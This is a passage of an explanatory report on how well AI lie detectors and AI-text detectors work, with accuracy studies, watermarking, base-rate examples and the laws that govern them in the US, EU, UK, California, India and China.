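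Neither extension was limited to a trial period, unlike the one for domestic abuse. The best British evidence still comes from sex offenders in two regions more than a decade earlier, who disclosed more when officials tested them. A terrorist who has trained himself to resist questioning may react differently.

### Limits on the verdict, few limits on admissions

The three systems differ most in what happens when someone refuses a test or admits something during it.

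| | Private employees (US) | Energy Department staff (2006 rule) | Offenders on licence (England and Wales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Not enough alone for dismissal | Loss of access to protected information | Possible return to prison |
| Failed test | Not enough alone for dismissal | Not enough alone for loss of job or access | Not enough alone for return to prison, but can lead to tighter supervision |
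| Admission | Can support dismissal | Can support further action | Can lead to return to prison, but prosecutors cannot use it in a trial |

All three prevent officials or employers from imposing the heaviest penalty, such as dismissal or a return to prison, because of a failed test alone, but milder measures can still follow. In the pilot that Gannon and colleagues evaluated, probation officers could tighten controls on an offender who failed and admitted nothing, and the plan was to test him again after three months instead of six. The limit on penalties protects people from the most obvious misuse of a doubtful result, but it also gives an examiner a reason to seek an admission, which can justify a penalty that the chart cannot. The outcome therefore depends more on the interrogation when a law gives the chart less weight. An innocent person who keeps denying the accusation has some protection,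 but anyone who makes a false or exaggerated admission to explain a failed test may lose it.

The laws also control the examiner's conduct much more than the accuracy of the verdict. An examiner can finish the required training, ask only permitted questions and record everything, and still fail a large share of the truthful people he tests. Congress made officials consider an independent scientific review in only one of the three cases, that of the Energy Department. The number of people facing tests there fell sharply afterwards, but nearly five years passed between Congress's order and the new rule, and the department kept the random tests.

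## Do AI lie detectors for people have better evidence behind them?

The AI lie detectors that governments and companies have tried so far do not have better evidence behind them than the polygraph. Most of the published accuracy figures come from the systems' developers, usually from tests on volunteers who were told to lie. Language models have recently done much better at judging lies from words alone, but those lies were also staged. Polygraph laws mostly regulate the examiner, and an AI lie detector may not have one, because software can ask the questions, record the answers and score them within minutes.

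### Voice stress and brain scans

Companies were selling replacements for the polygraph long before the current AI boom. Voice stress analyzers look for changes in speech that supposedly come from the strain of lying. *POLYGRAPH ALTERNATIVE IS A LIAR* (2004) reported that police and insurance investigators used them widely, although several federally funded studies had found little or no evidence that they worked. American forces used one in Iraq and at Guantánamo Bay, even though Pentagon studies had found it less accurate than a coin toss. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, called the technique "useless" in a report described by the Federation of American Scientists (2021).

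One of the best tests of the technology took place in an Oklahoma jail. In a 2007 study funded by the US National Institute of Justice, Damphousse and colleagues asked 319 recent arrestees about their drug use. They ran the answers through two commercial voice programs and checked them against urine tests. The programs flagged about 15 percent of the people who lied and about 8 percent of those who told the truth. A urine test doesn't depend on who confesses, so it is a more reliable check than polygraph researchers have usually had. Still, thinking the software would catch them may have discouraged some arrestees from lying. About 14 percent lied, compared with about 40 percent in an earlier survey at the same jail.

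Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also tried using voice software to pick out benefit claimants for closer checks. It began trials with local councils in 2007 and dropped the software in 2010 because the results were too inconsistent.

In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeals court considered whether a psychologist accused of health insurance fraud should have been allowed to show jurors the results of a commercial lie detection test that tracks blood flow in the brain. His first scans suggested that he was truthful about one set of charges and deceptive about the other. The testing company blamed fatigue, scanned him again and reported that he was truthful. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the results, partly because nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory. If a company can explain away a bad result and repeat the test, many guilty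 clients will eventually pass.

### How the software learns

To build an AI lie detector, developers need recordings of people lying and telling the truth. They can seldom find out who lied in real life, so they usually stage the lies. Software then turns each recording into numbers, such as pupil width, blink rate, the pitch of the voice or how often the speaker uses a certain word. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, finds the combination of numbers that best separates the liars from the truthful people. Finally, the developers test it on people whose recordings were not used to build it and choose a cut-off between the two groups.

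The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups, and that may not be lying. *Assessing Deception in Questionnaire Surveys With Eye-Tracking* explains that mental effort usually widens the pupils and slows blinking, and that lying is thought to take effort. But remembering takes effort too, so an honest traveller trying to recall a hotel's name may look like a liar. Emotional arousal and tiredness also change how the eyes move.

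Lying also takes different forms. In *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception*, Foucher, de Leon-Martinez and Moro (2025) studied volunteers who revealed, hid or lied about the value of a playing card. Their best classifier could tell revealing from hiding up to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it also had to recognise people who pretended to hold a different card, it was right 49 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, which uses a similar task, also notes that hiding a card and faking one produce different eye movements. A classifier trained on one kind of lie may therefore miss another.

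Lie detection from facial expressions has an even worse record. From 2007 to 2013 the US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million training airport officers to use a list of 94 criteria to spot potential terrorists. The criteria included microexpressions, which are very brief facial expressions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) criticises the agency for starting the programme without scientific validation. Software might notice expressions that an officer misses, but this helps only if liars' expressions differ from those of truthful people.

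### Judging lies from words

People are poor lie detectors. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether others were lying. These judges were right 54 percent of the time and recognised truths (61 percent) more often than lies (47 percent). A developer can therefore advertise software as better than a human even if it is wrong in a third of cases.

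Some language models appear to do far better than that. The blogger Philosophy bear (2026) tested them in *Lie detection and language models*, using statements that researchers had collected in 2017. Eighty volunteers had each described a person they liked and a person they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. With enough information, the models could tell how a speaker really felt up to 94 percent of the time.

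This is the best recent evidence that AI can detect lies, and other researchers can check it by running the same statements through other models. But the speakers had little to lose, and each talked at some length about feelings. Someone lying about whether he packed his own bag may only say "yes", which gives a language model almost no text to analyze. The result also doesn't apply to the cameras and eye trackers that agencies have been buying.

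### EyeDetect

Converus, a company in Utah, sells the best-known commercial AI lie detector, EyeDetect. The person being tested reads statements on a screen and marks them true or false while an infrared camera records their eyes. The software compares their reactions to statements about different topics, as polygraph examiners do with their questions. The test takes about half an hour and produces a score from 1 to 100, and scores below 50 count as deceptive. Converus puts the test's accuracy at 86 to 88 percent and has more than 500 customers in 43 countries, according to Utah Business' *Move over, polygraph*. Customers use it to screen job applicants and monitor people on parole, among other things.

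Slides published by the Oregon Legislature, apparently from the company, list seven laboratory studies with 40 to 145 participants each, 638 in all, and an average accuracy of about 86 percent. A field study of 154 people, which asked about drug use, sabotage and espionage, reported that EyeDetect caught 84.5 percent of the guilty and cleared 87.8 percent of the innocent. The slides call this accuracy comparable to that of an expertly run polygraph test.

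Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the product. Kircher and Raskin (2016) disclose in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* that they have financial interests in Converus. Kircher is the company's chief scientist and helped create EyeDetect. A book chapter he wrote shows accuracy for guilty people falling to 50 percent in some studies, according to a WIRED article republished by ANZ Bluenotes. In 2020, a member of Converus's advisory board said he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until others had replicated the results, because the data came mostly from one laboratory (The Intercept, 2023).

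The WIRED reporter also tried a demonstration much like the polygraph examiner's card trick, in which EyeDetect had to identify a number he picked between 1 and 10. He picked 1, and the software identified it as 3. The company's representative then explained that the range included only 2 to 9. The software got the next number right, but that is little evidence that it can catch a thief.

Suppose the field study's figures are correct, and an agency uses EyeDetect to screen the National Research Council's hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test would flag about eight spies and 1,220 loyal employees, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be spies. The polygraph does about as badly in the same example.

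The Pentagon has run its own tests. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* describes a 2022 trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency that produced "mixed results". The Pentagon's National Center for Credibility Assessment, the successor to the Defense Department's polygraph institute, then had Oak Ridge National Laboratory write a new scoring algorithm. Congress added $3 million to the programme in the 2023 budget, and the University of Maryland and Texas A&M University took on further trials. The agency in charge says it expects to give the results to decision makers but doesn't mention publishing them. Security clearance directives do not authorise using eye measurements as evidence.

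In a newer comparison from Poland, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, eye tracking scored somewhat higher than a polygraph in tests on the same volunteers. But the researchers had developed the eye-tracking method themselves. The Centre for Forensic Neuroscience also points out that the two tests differed in format, scoring, and the number of items and repetitions, so the eye tracker may not be the reason for the better result.

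### Screening travellers by webcam

The European Union paid for a more ambitious system, iBorderCtrl, between 2016 and 2019. As Popular Science's *Here’s how an AI lie detector can tell when you’re fibbing* describes, travellers would answer questions from a computer-animated border guard by webcam before leaving home. Software would look for signs of lying in their faces and flag travellers for officers at the border to check more closely.

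In 2018, the researchers who built the lie detector reported that it was about 75 percent accurate in a test on 32 volunteers playing honest or dishonest travellers. When the journalist Ludovica Jona tried it at the Hungarian border the next year, she answered 16 questions truthfully, and it marked four of her answers as lies.

If 10 of every 10,000 travellers were smugglers, and a system like this caught three quarters of them but wrongly flagged a quarter of honest travellers, officers would have to check about 2,500 people to find seven or eight smugglers. A trial with 32 people is also far too small to show whether the system makes more errors for some nationalities or age groups.

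A second project ran from 2018 to 2021 with nearly €8 million from the European Commission. The Dutch research institute TNO and the company Vicarvision filmed people playing a card game in which some had to bluff, and looked for signs such as forced smiles or leaning back. According to NL Times' *Dutch researchers tested AI lie detection for EU border checks* (2026), the findings on how well the resulting tool works are still classified.

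TNO says the tool "detects no lies" and only identifies physical behaviours that could help officers tell truths from lies. The US Energy Department similarly changed its wording when its polygraph examiners began reporting a "significant response" instead of deception. Bruno Verschuere, a professor of forensic psychology in Amsterdam, replied that a tool for telling truth from lies is a lie detector, whatever its makers call it. He said hundreds of studies had found only a very weak link between nonverbal behaviour and lying. Vicarvision has since prohibited customers from using its software for lie detection.

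### The Pentagon's Polygraph+

The largest known American project aims to automate the polygraph. In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited companies to build a system called Polygraph+. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* reported that the unit wanted sensors that work without touching the person, software that scores the results instead of a human examiner, and a dashboard that shows the score during the interview.

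The unit chose Presage Technologies, which uses ordinary cameras to measure heart and breathing rates, and Altec Research, which built a prototype that tracks head movement, skin temperature and facial pore activity. Four universities, including Carnegie Mellon and MIT, joined the project to evaluate the prototypes, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*.

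The original requirements called for validating the new sensors against the measures that polygraph examiners already use. That is a sensible way to check whether a camera can read a pulse as well as an arm cuff can, but it can't show whether the pulse reveals a lie. The finished system also had to perform better than current methods, but nobody knows how accurate those methods are in security screening. Under the solicitation, laboratory validation would be followed by approval to run the system on military networks, and the Pentagon could give a successful company a production contract without further competition.

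Reports in September 2026 revealed that the Pentagon was asking Congress for $30.3 million to continue the work under the name Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan provides $6.42 million for 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million a year from 2028 to 2031. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the federal government, would use the system to vet staff and look for insider threats. The request covers contactless sensing and machine-learning software to score the results. Congress had not approved it when the reports appeared.

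The journalist Amit Katwala asked several experts about the plan, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their answers. Sophie van der Zee, who studies deception in Rotterdam, said that people who know how such a test works can beat it. The law professor Marion Oswald feared that agencies would use the technology more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool. A prop could still produce admissions, as the fake lie detector did in the 1978 experiment, but the Pentagon probably would not need to spend $30 million on sensors to get them.

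Declassified slides suggest that the Pentagon had considered going further. Sternstein reports that as of July 2026 it had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When she asked about critics' concerns, the agency replied on 30 September that its current polygraph research did not use generative AI, large language models, facial coding of emotions, microexpressions or voice analysis. It said it would keep monitoring those technologies in case they became useful.

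These exclusions cover several of the techniques with the weakest evidence, but not the machine-learning software proposed in the budget request, which scores heart rate, breathing and sweating. The agency also didn't address other AI models mentioned in the slides, which researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" in what people say or write.

### How people respond to an AI's verdict

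A weak detector does less harm if people treat its verdicts with caution. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested whether people do. The researchers asked volunteers to write true and false statements about their weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart. The model was right about 67 percent of the time. More than 2,000 other people then judged the statements for money, knowing that half were false.

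People who judged without the AI were right slightly less than half the time and called only about a fifth of the statements lies. They seemed reluctant to accuse anyone. Among people who could ask for the AI's prediction, only about a third did. Of those who asked, about 85 percent called a statement a lie when the AI labeled it false. People who saw the prediction without asking for it followed it much less often.

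The people who asked for help were no more inclined to accuse others to begin with, so the verdict seems to have changed their behaviour. An agency that buys a lie detector has also chosen to seek its verdicts, and the agency's staff may be just as ready to act on them. The experiment can't show this directly, because an investigator has more evidence to consider and may have to justify a decision to a superior. Still, telling staff to treat the score as only one factor may achieve little if most people who ask for the score follow it.

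### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats AI "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when police, migration, asylum or border authorities use them. The Act does not ban such tools, but other laws that forbid them still apply. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the tools are. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

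The duty to state a system's accuracy goes further than the American and British polygraph laws. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum, and makers of these tools generally check their own compliance. Systems used by police and border authorities are also listed in a part of the EU's register that the public can't see. An outside scientist may therefore be unable to check a maker's claim that its border system is 75 percent accurate.

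The Act bans AI that infers emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't use software meant to detect nervousness from a job applicant's face. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that reports only deception, because lying is not an emotion. The ban doesn't cover software that analyzes written answers.

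American employers face a similar uncertainty. The 1988 federal ban on lie detectors covers the polygraph and "any other similar device" used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. EyeDetect fits that description well, since it measures the body to judge whether someone is lying. Interview software that analyses a face through a webcam could fit too, but an employer might argue that a program is not a device, or that a score for "integrity" is not an opinion on honesty. A program that analyses only an applicant's written answers looks more like the paper honesty tests that the federal rule exempts.

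A broader Massachusetts law forbids employers to use any device, mechanism, instrument or written examination that purports to help detect deception or verify truthfulness. Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at CVS, sued the company under this law over a video interview that he said software had analysed for signs of honesty. A federal judge allowed the case to go ahead in 2024, but the parties settled before any court decided whether the software was a lie detector.

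### Where the parallel is closest

Unlike the polygraph, language models that judge words allow researchers to run the same statements thousands of times, without an examiner whose manner might affect the outcome, and publish every error. Researchers still need to know which statements are real lies, but they could find out as the Oklahoma study did, by asking about something a laboratory test can confirm.

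EyeDetect and Polygraph+ are much closer to the polygraph. Both check the body for signs of lying, and their main customers include agencies and employers that previously used polygraphs. Raskin helped develop the Utah method of scoring polygraph charts before he and Kircher worked on EyeDetect. The institute that trains the government's polygraph examiners is helping to develop Polygraph+, although the National Research Council advised giving much of this research to outsiders.

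Automation could also remove a practical limit on testing. Under the 1988 Act, an examiner may test no more than five people a day. A camera that needs no examiner could test everyone who enters a building. Even if it were as accurate as the best studies suggest polygraphs are, it would flag far more innocent people than polygraph examiners could.

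## How reliable are AI-content detectors, and which rules depend on them?

Independent researchers have confirmed on thousands of texts that the best AI text detectors of 2026 rarely flag writing that is entirely human. No lie detector has comparable evidence behind it. The same tools do much worse when a person and an AI wrote a text together, or when someone has reworked AI text to disguise it. Many universities adopted detectors in 2023, when the tools were far less accurate. Lawmakers have mostly avoided relying on detectors and instead require AI companies to mark their systems' output.

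A detector can look for such a mark or infer from the content alone that an AI produced it. The two methods lead to very different errors, even though the user may see the same verdict from both.

### Inferring authorship from the text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write by choosing one likely word after another. The simplest detectors therefore measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model and record the probability that the model assigns to each word, given the words before it. After "She poured herself a cup of", for example, "tea" has a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

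score = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability of each word given the words before it. A higher score means a more predictable text, and the detector labels any text scoring above a cut-off as AI-written. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of AI use in academic reviewing, tests a detector of this kind, among others.

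People also write predictable prose, especially if they have a small vocabulary or are following a template. The polygraph has the same problem with truthful people who are afraid.

Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram use trained classifiers instead. Their developers collect human texts, have language models write others, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. As with AI lie detectors, the classifier learns whatever differences separate the two groups. If most of the human examples were news reports and most of the AI examples were essays, it might learn to recognise essays. Pangram's developers reduce this risk by matching human texts with AI texts that closely resemble them. They also search for examples the classifier gets wrong and train it further on those.

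Pangram divides a text into segments, scores each one and then labels the whole text, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). A positive result means that the text resembles examples of AI writing. To find out how often human writing also resembles them, the developers have to test the detector on a lot of it.

### Reading a mark left on purpose

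A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system puts into its output. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark the company is adding to its language model, Claude, which is based on a method from Google DeepMind. When Claude writes "The weather today was cold and", it could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it normally uses a random number to choose. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the last few words. The text looks just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

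A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a human writer's words match the key half the time, and a watermarked model's words match it 65 percent of the time. In a passage with 20 free choices, the model would typically match the key 13 times, but a human would match it at least that often by luck in about 13 percent of passages. With 200 free choices, the model would match it about 130 times, and a human would reach that total in fewer than one in 50,000 passages.

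The same kind of calculation is possible for the concealed information test but not for word predictability, because no one can know beforehand how predictable an honest student's prose should be.

Watermark detection misses a lot of AI-generated text. Factual passages and computer code carry little of the pattern because the model often has little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" is correct. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's key also can't detect text from another company's model.

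A correct detection result can still mislead readers about whose ideas a text contains. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with AI watermarks in them. Anthropic replies that proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a watermark, but that a translation carries one because Claude chooses every word. If a student writes an essay in Vietnamese and has Claude translate it, the watermark correctly shows that Claude was involved, but a teacher would be wrong to conclude that Claude composed the argument.

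A program that makes an image or other file can also attach a provenance record, which describes the file's origin, and sign it with a secret cryptographic key. Other software can then check the signature to detect whether anyone has altered the record or the file. Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, but removing one is easy because a screenshot doesn't copy the record. Text copied from a chat window has nowhere to store such a record.

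Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a particular AI system was involved, but finding none is very weak evidence that a person did the work, because the text may have come from a model that doesn't add one or somebody may have removed it. Watermarks are therefore useful for tracing a picture on social media, but much less useful to a teacher who wants to know whether a student wrote an essay.

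### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a free tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023. By the company's figures, it caught 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. At those rates, if it had checked 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written, it would have flagged 260 AI-written essays and 810 human ones, so about three quarters of its flags would have been wrong. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

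The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-generated. The detectors were far more accurate on essays by American schoolchildren. Do (2026) explains in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that many detectors treat plain, repetitive phrasing as a sign of AI, and people writing carefully in a second language tend to use fewer words and sentence patterns. In a second test that supports this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false positive rate fell to about 12 percent.

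The sample was small and the tools are now out of date, so the 61 percent figure is weak evidence of how any detector on sale today performs. But the study showed that a detector's errors can fall mainly on one group of people, which an average error rate hides. Polygraph researchers have suspected that the polygraph has a similar problem with people from stigmatised groups.

### Tests of newer tools

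Researchers can test text detectors much more easily than lie detectors because they have an almost unlimited supply of text they know is human-written. For example, no applicant can have used ChatGPT for an essay submitted in 2019, because it came out in November 2022.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT's release. Both tools had very low false positive rates when only essays labelled "AI" were counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a much larger test of the latest version of Pangram, using up to 750 words from each of 20,100 web pages that dated from before AI-generated text became common online. Pangram flagged two of them, about one in 10,000. A freely available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, about 8 percent, and Pangram found no AI writing in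 any of those. A school that reads about Pangram's accuracy and then uses a free tool could make hundreds of times as many false accusations.

A low false positive rate is of little use if a detector misses most AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent language models, and neither tool made a mistake. Samples of that size can't rule out a modest error rate, though. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts would have about a 13 percent chance of making no errors on 200 of them. Pangram did worse on non-English AI texts in the web study, catching 71 percent of them, while the free detector caught 36 percent.

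Detectors may do somewhat worse in a classroom, because developers may have trained them on old web pages and public test collections but not on newly written student essays. Human style may also be changing as people read more AI text and pick up its habits. Low error rates on web pages also don't show that detectors are no longer biased against second-language writers, so a university with many international students needs to know the false positive rate for those students.

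Comparing two detectors doesn't settle which is right. Researchers studying American newspapers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The tools disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI-generated and GPTZero labelled human. The articles were published after ChatGPT's release, so their dates can't rule out AI writing. The older version of Pangram that the researchers used may have mislabelled more human writing as AI-generated, or GPTZero may have missed more AI text.

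Software that looks for AI-made images, audio and video has performed worse outside the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024. On this collection, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors fell by about half for video compared with older test collections, and by nearly as much for audio and images. Commercial tools did better but still fell short of human forensic experts. Image and video generators have improved a great deal since, so detectors may now perform better or worse than these results suggest.

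### Edited, mixed and disguised text

Most of the good results come from texts that were wholly human or wholly AI-written. GPTZero and Pangram have a "mixed" label for texts that seem to combine the two. In the study of admissions essays, the false positive rate rose sharply when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI. With GPTZero, it rose about tenfold if they also accepted low-confidence verdicts. A university's false positive rate therefore depends partly on which labels it acts on.

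This matters for rules that allow some uses of AI but forbid others. For instance, an academic conference may let reviewers use a language model to polish their prose but not to write the review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* concludes that organisers can't enforce such a rule because detectors don't reliably distinguish a polished human review from an AI-written one. A reviewer who followed the rule could therefore be accused of breaking it.

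People can also disguise AI text with "humanizers", which rewrite it to remove the patterns that detectors look for. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that this rewriting eliminated most of the high scores Pangram gave to AI versions of texts from 2023 to 2025. Developers can train a detector on humanized text, but the makers of humanizers can then test their software against the new version. A detector will probably catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged, but it may miss someone who disguises the text first. Security agencies face the same problem with the polygraph, which may miss trained spies.

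### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. The table shows the results at two base rates.

| | 10% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human essays flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 48% |

If one essay in ten is AI-written, about nine flags in ten are right. If one in a hundred is, slightly fewer than half of the university's accusations would be right. With the false positive rate that Pangram achieved on old web pages, the university would wrongly flag only about one essay in either case. In polygraph screening, by contrast, most alarms are false even by the profession's own figures.

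Do cites a survey in which 12 percent of British undergraduates said in 2026 that they had put AI-generated text directly into their submissions, up from 3 percent in 2024. That suggests a base rate closer to the table's first column than its second. But 94 percent said they used generative AI for assessed work in some way, so many essays are written by a student with an AI's help and fit neither row of the table.

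Small error rates also add up over a degree. If each honest essay has a 1 percent chance of being falsely flagged, a student who writes 40 of them has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. This assumes the errors are independent. If a detector tends to flag a student's usual style, that student may be flagged repeatedly while others never are, and a teacher may wrongly take the repeated flags as confirmation that the student used AI.

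### Newby v. Adelphi

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with. His professor, Micah Oelze, ran it through the AI detector sold by Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism-detection software. The detector rated the essay 100 percent AI-generated. Oelze gave it a zero and reported Newby for misconduct.

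Newby denied using AI to write the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave it a 0 percent chance of being AI-written. At least one of the three detectors was badly wrong, though these results don't prove that Newby wrote the essay. The university's academic integrity officer nevertheless found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

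The next day Oelze emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the accusation again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

Newby went to court, and in January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. Marber (2026) held in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that Oelze's email had undermined the accusation. The university had also broken its own rules by denying Newby an adviser of his choice and failing to consider the results from the other two detectors. His appeal was not a real one because it went to the officer who had made the original decision.

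Marber made no finding about the accuracy of Turnitin or the other tools, so the case isn't a ruling that AI detectors don't work. New York courts review whether a private university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules, but they don't retry its disciplinary cases. A university that gave the student an adviser, considered all the evidence and sent the appeal to somebody new might win a similar case even if its detector was no better. As with the 1988 polygraph law, these protections don't make the test more accurate.

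### Universities and regulators respond

Some universities have stopped using detectors. Turnitin reported a false positive rate of about 1 percent when it launched its detector in 2023. Vanderbilt University had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software in 2022, and calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. It switched the detector off in August 2023. Several other American universities also stepped back from automated detection, according to Do. In Australia, Curtin University disabled Turnitin's detector at the start of 2026.

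Vanderbilt's estimate was an upper limit, because it assumed that students had written every paper themselves. But it shows how an administrator can use an error rate before anyone is accused. Polygraph screeners could never do this properly because nobody knew their error rate.

Do, who runs an education technology company, recommends that universities publish the false positive rate they assume and never treat a score as sufficient proof of misconduct. A university can also check drafts and a document's version history, and talk to the student about the essay. This evidence doesn't depend on the detector, but it is imperfect, since a student can copy out an AI's answer by hand and learn to discuss it. An agency that suspects an employee of lying often has nothing comparable to check.

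Magazine editors now use detectors to screen submissions too, and some writers say the tools have wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated (Johnston, 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*). A rejected writer usually has fewer rights than a student, because an editor doesn't have to give a reason or hear an appeal.

Regulators can also act against sellers who exaggerate their detectors' accuracy. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, accused Workado of advertising its AI-content detector as 98 percent accurate when independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The commission said Workado had trained the tool on academic writing but sold it for a much wider range of text. The final order, issued that August, bars the company from making accuracy claims about such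 products without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers.

The National Research Council had warned buyers of lie detectors about sellers who apply results from one kind of situation to all others, and the Workado case addressed the same problem. But the commission acted only after people had bought the tool. Its order doesn't set a minimum accuracy for other detectors, and it can't undo decisions that teachers or employers have already based on wrong results.

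### Europe requires marks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce, in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it.

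According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, exceptions to the marking duty include computer code and AI tools that only help with standard editing. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. It generally requires images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs to carry both a signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with major AI companies and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. When Anthropic announced its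 watermark in August 2026, critics complained that watermarks make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in texts below that threshold.

Companies must also provide a free tool for detecting their own marks. They may restrict the tool for text watermarks to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because its results could mislead the public. Schools and universities count as experts, so a teacher might see a result that the accused student can't check.

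The code does not require companies to detect AI content by inference. They may choose to offer "forensic" detection, which looks for signs of AI in content whose marks someone has removed. According to the code, these methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's standards. The European drafters thus assessed whether the methods were ready before deciding against a mandate, while Congress had no comparable assessment when it ordered polygraph tests at the Energy Department in 1999.

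The marks need testing too. Under the code, companies are to measure how often their detectors make mistakes, on texts of different lengths and after changes such as cropping or paraphrasing. The code doesn't set a maximum error rate, and companies can use their own tests until regulators recognise common ones. Bringing in independent experts is optional. Outside scientists will have to use the public tools to check the companies' figures.

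By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. The list doesn't include the AI company xAI or the image generator Midjourney. Companies that haven't signed must still follow the law and show in some other way that their marks are good enough. The law can do little about people who run a freely available model on their own computers and turn the watermark off.

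### California, India and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, audio and video but not text. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed in the content a hidden record of the company, the system and the time of creation, offer a free tool that reads the record, and let users add a visible label. An amendment in 2025 moved the start date to 2 August 2026. It also requires large online platforms to check content for standard provenance records starting in 2027, but not to judge whether content without them is AI-generated.

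India and China require more of platforms. India's amended rules for online services took effect in February 2026 and cover realistic synthetic images, audio and video. Services that create such content must label it and, where feasible, embed a permanent record of its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take reasonable technical steps to check the answer. If a user says no and the file has no label or origin record, the platform may have only the content itself to check.

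China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go furthest. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of output and put hidden marks in file metadata. A platform that finds a hidden mark must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader says the content was made by AI, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI output.

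| Law | Content | Must AI companies mark it? | Must anyone infer AI origin without a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
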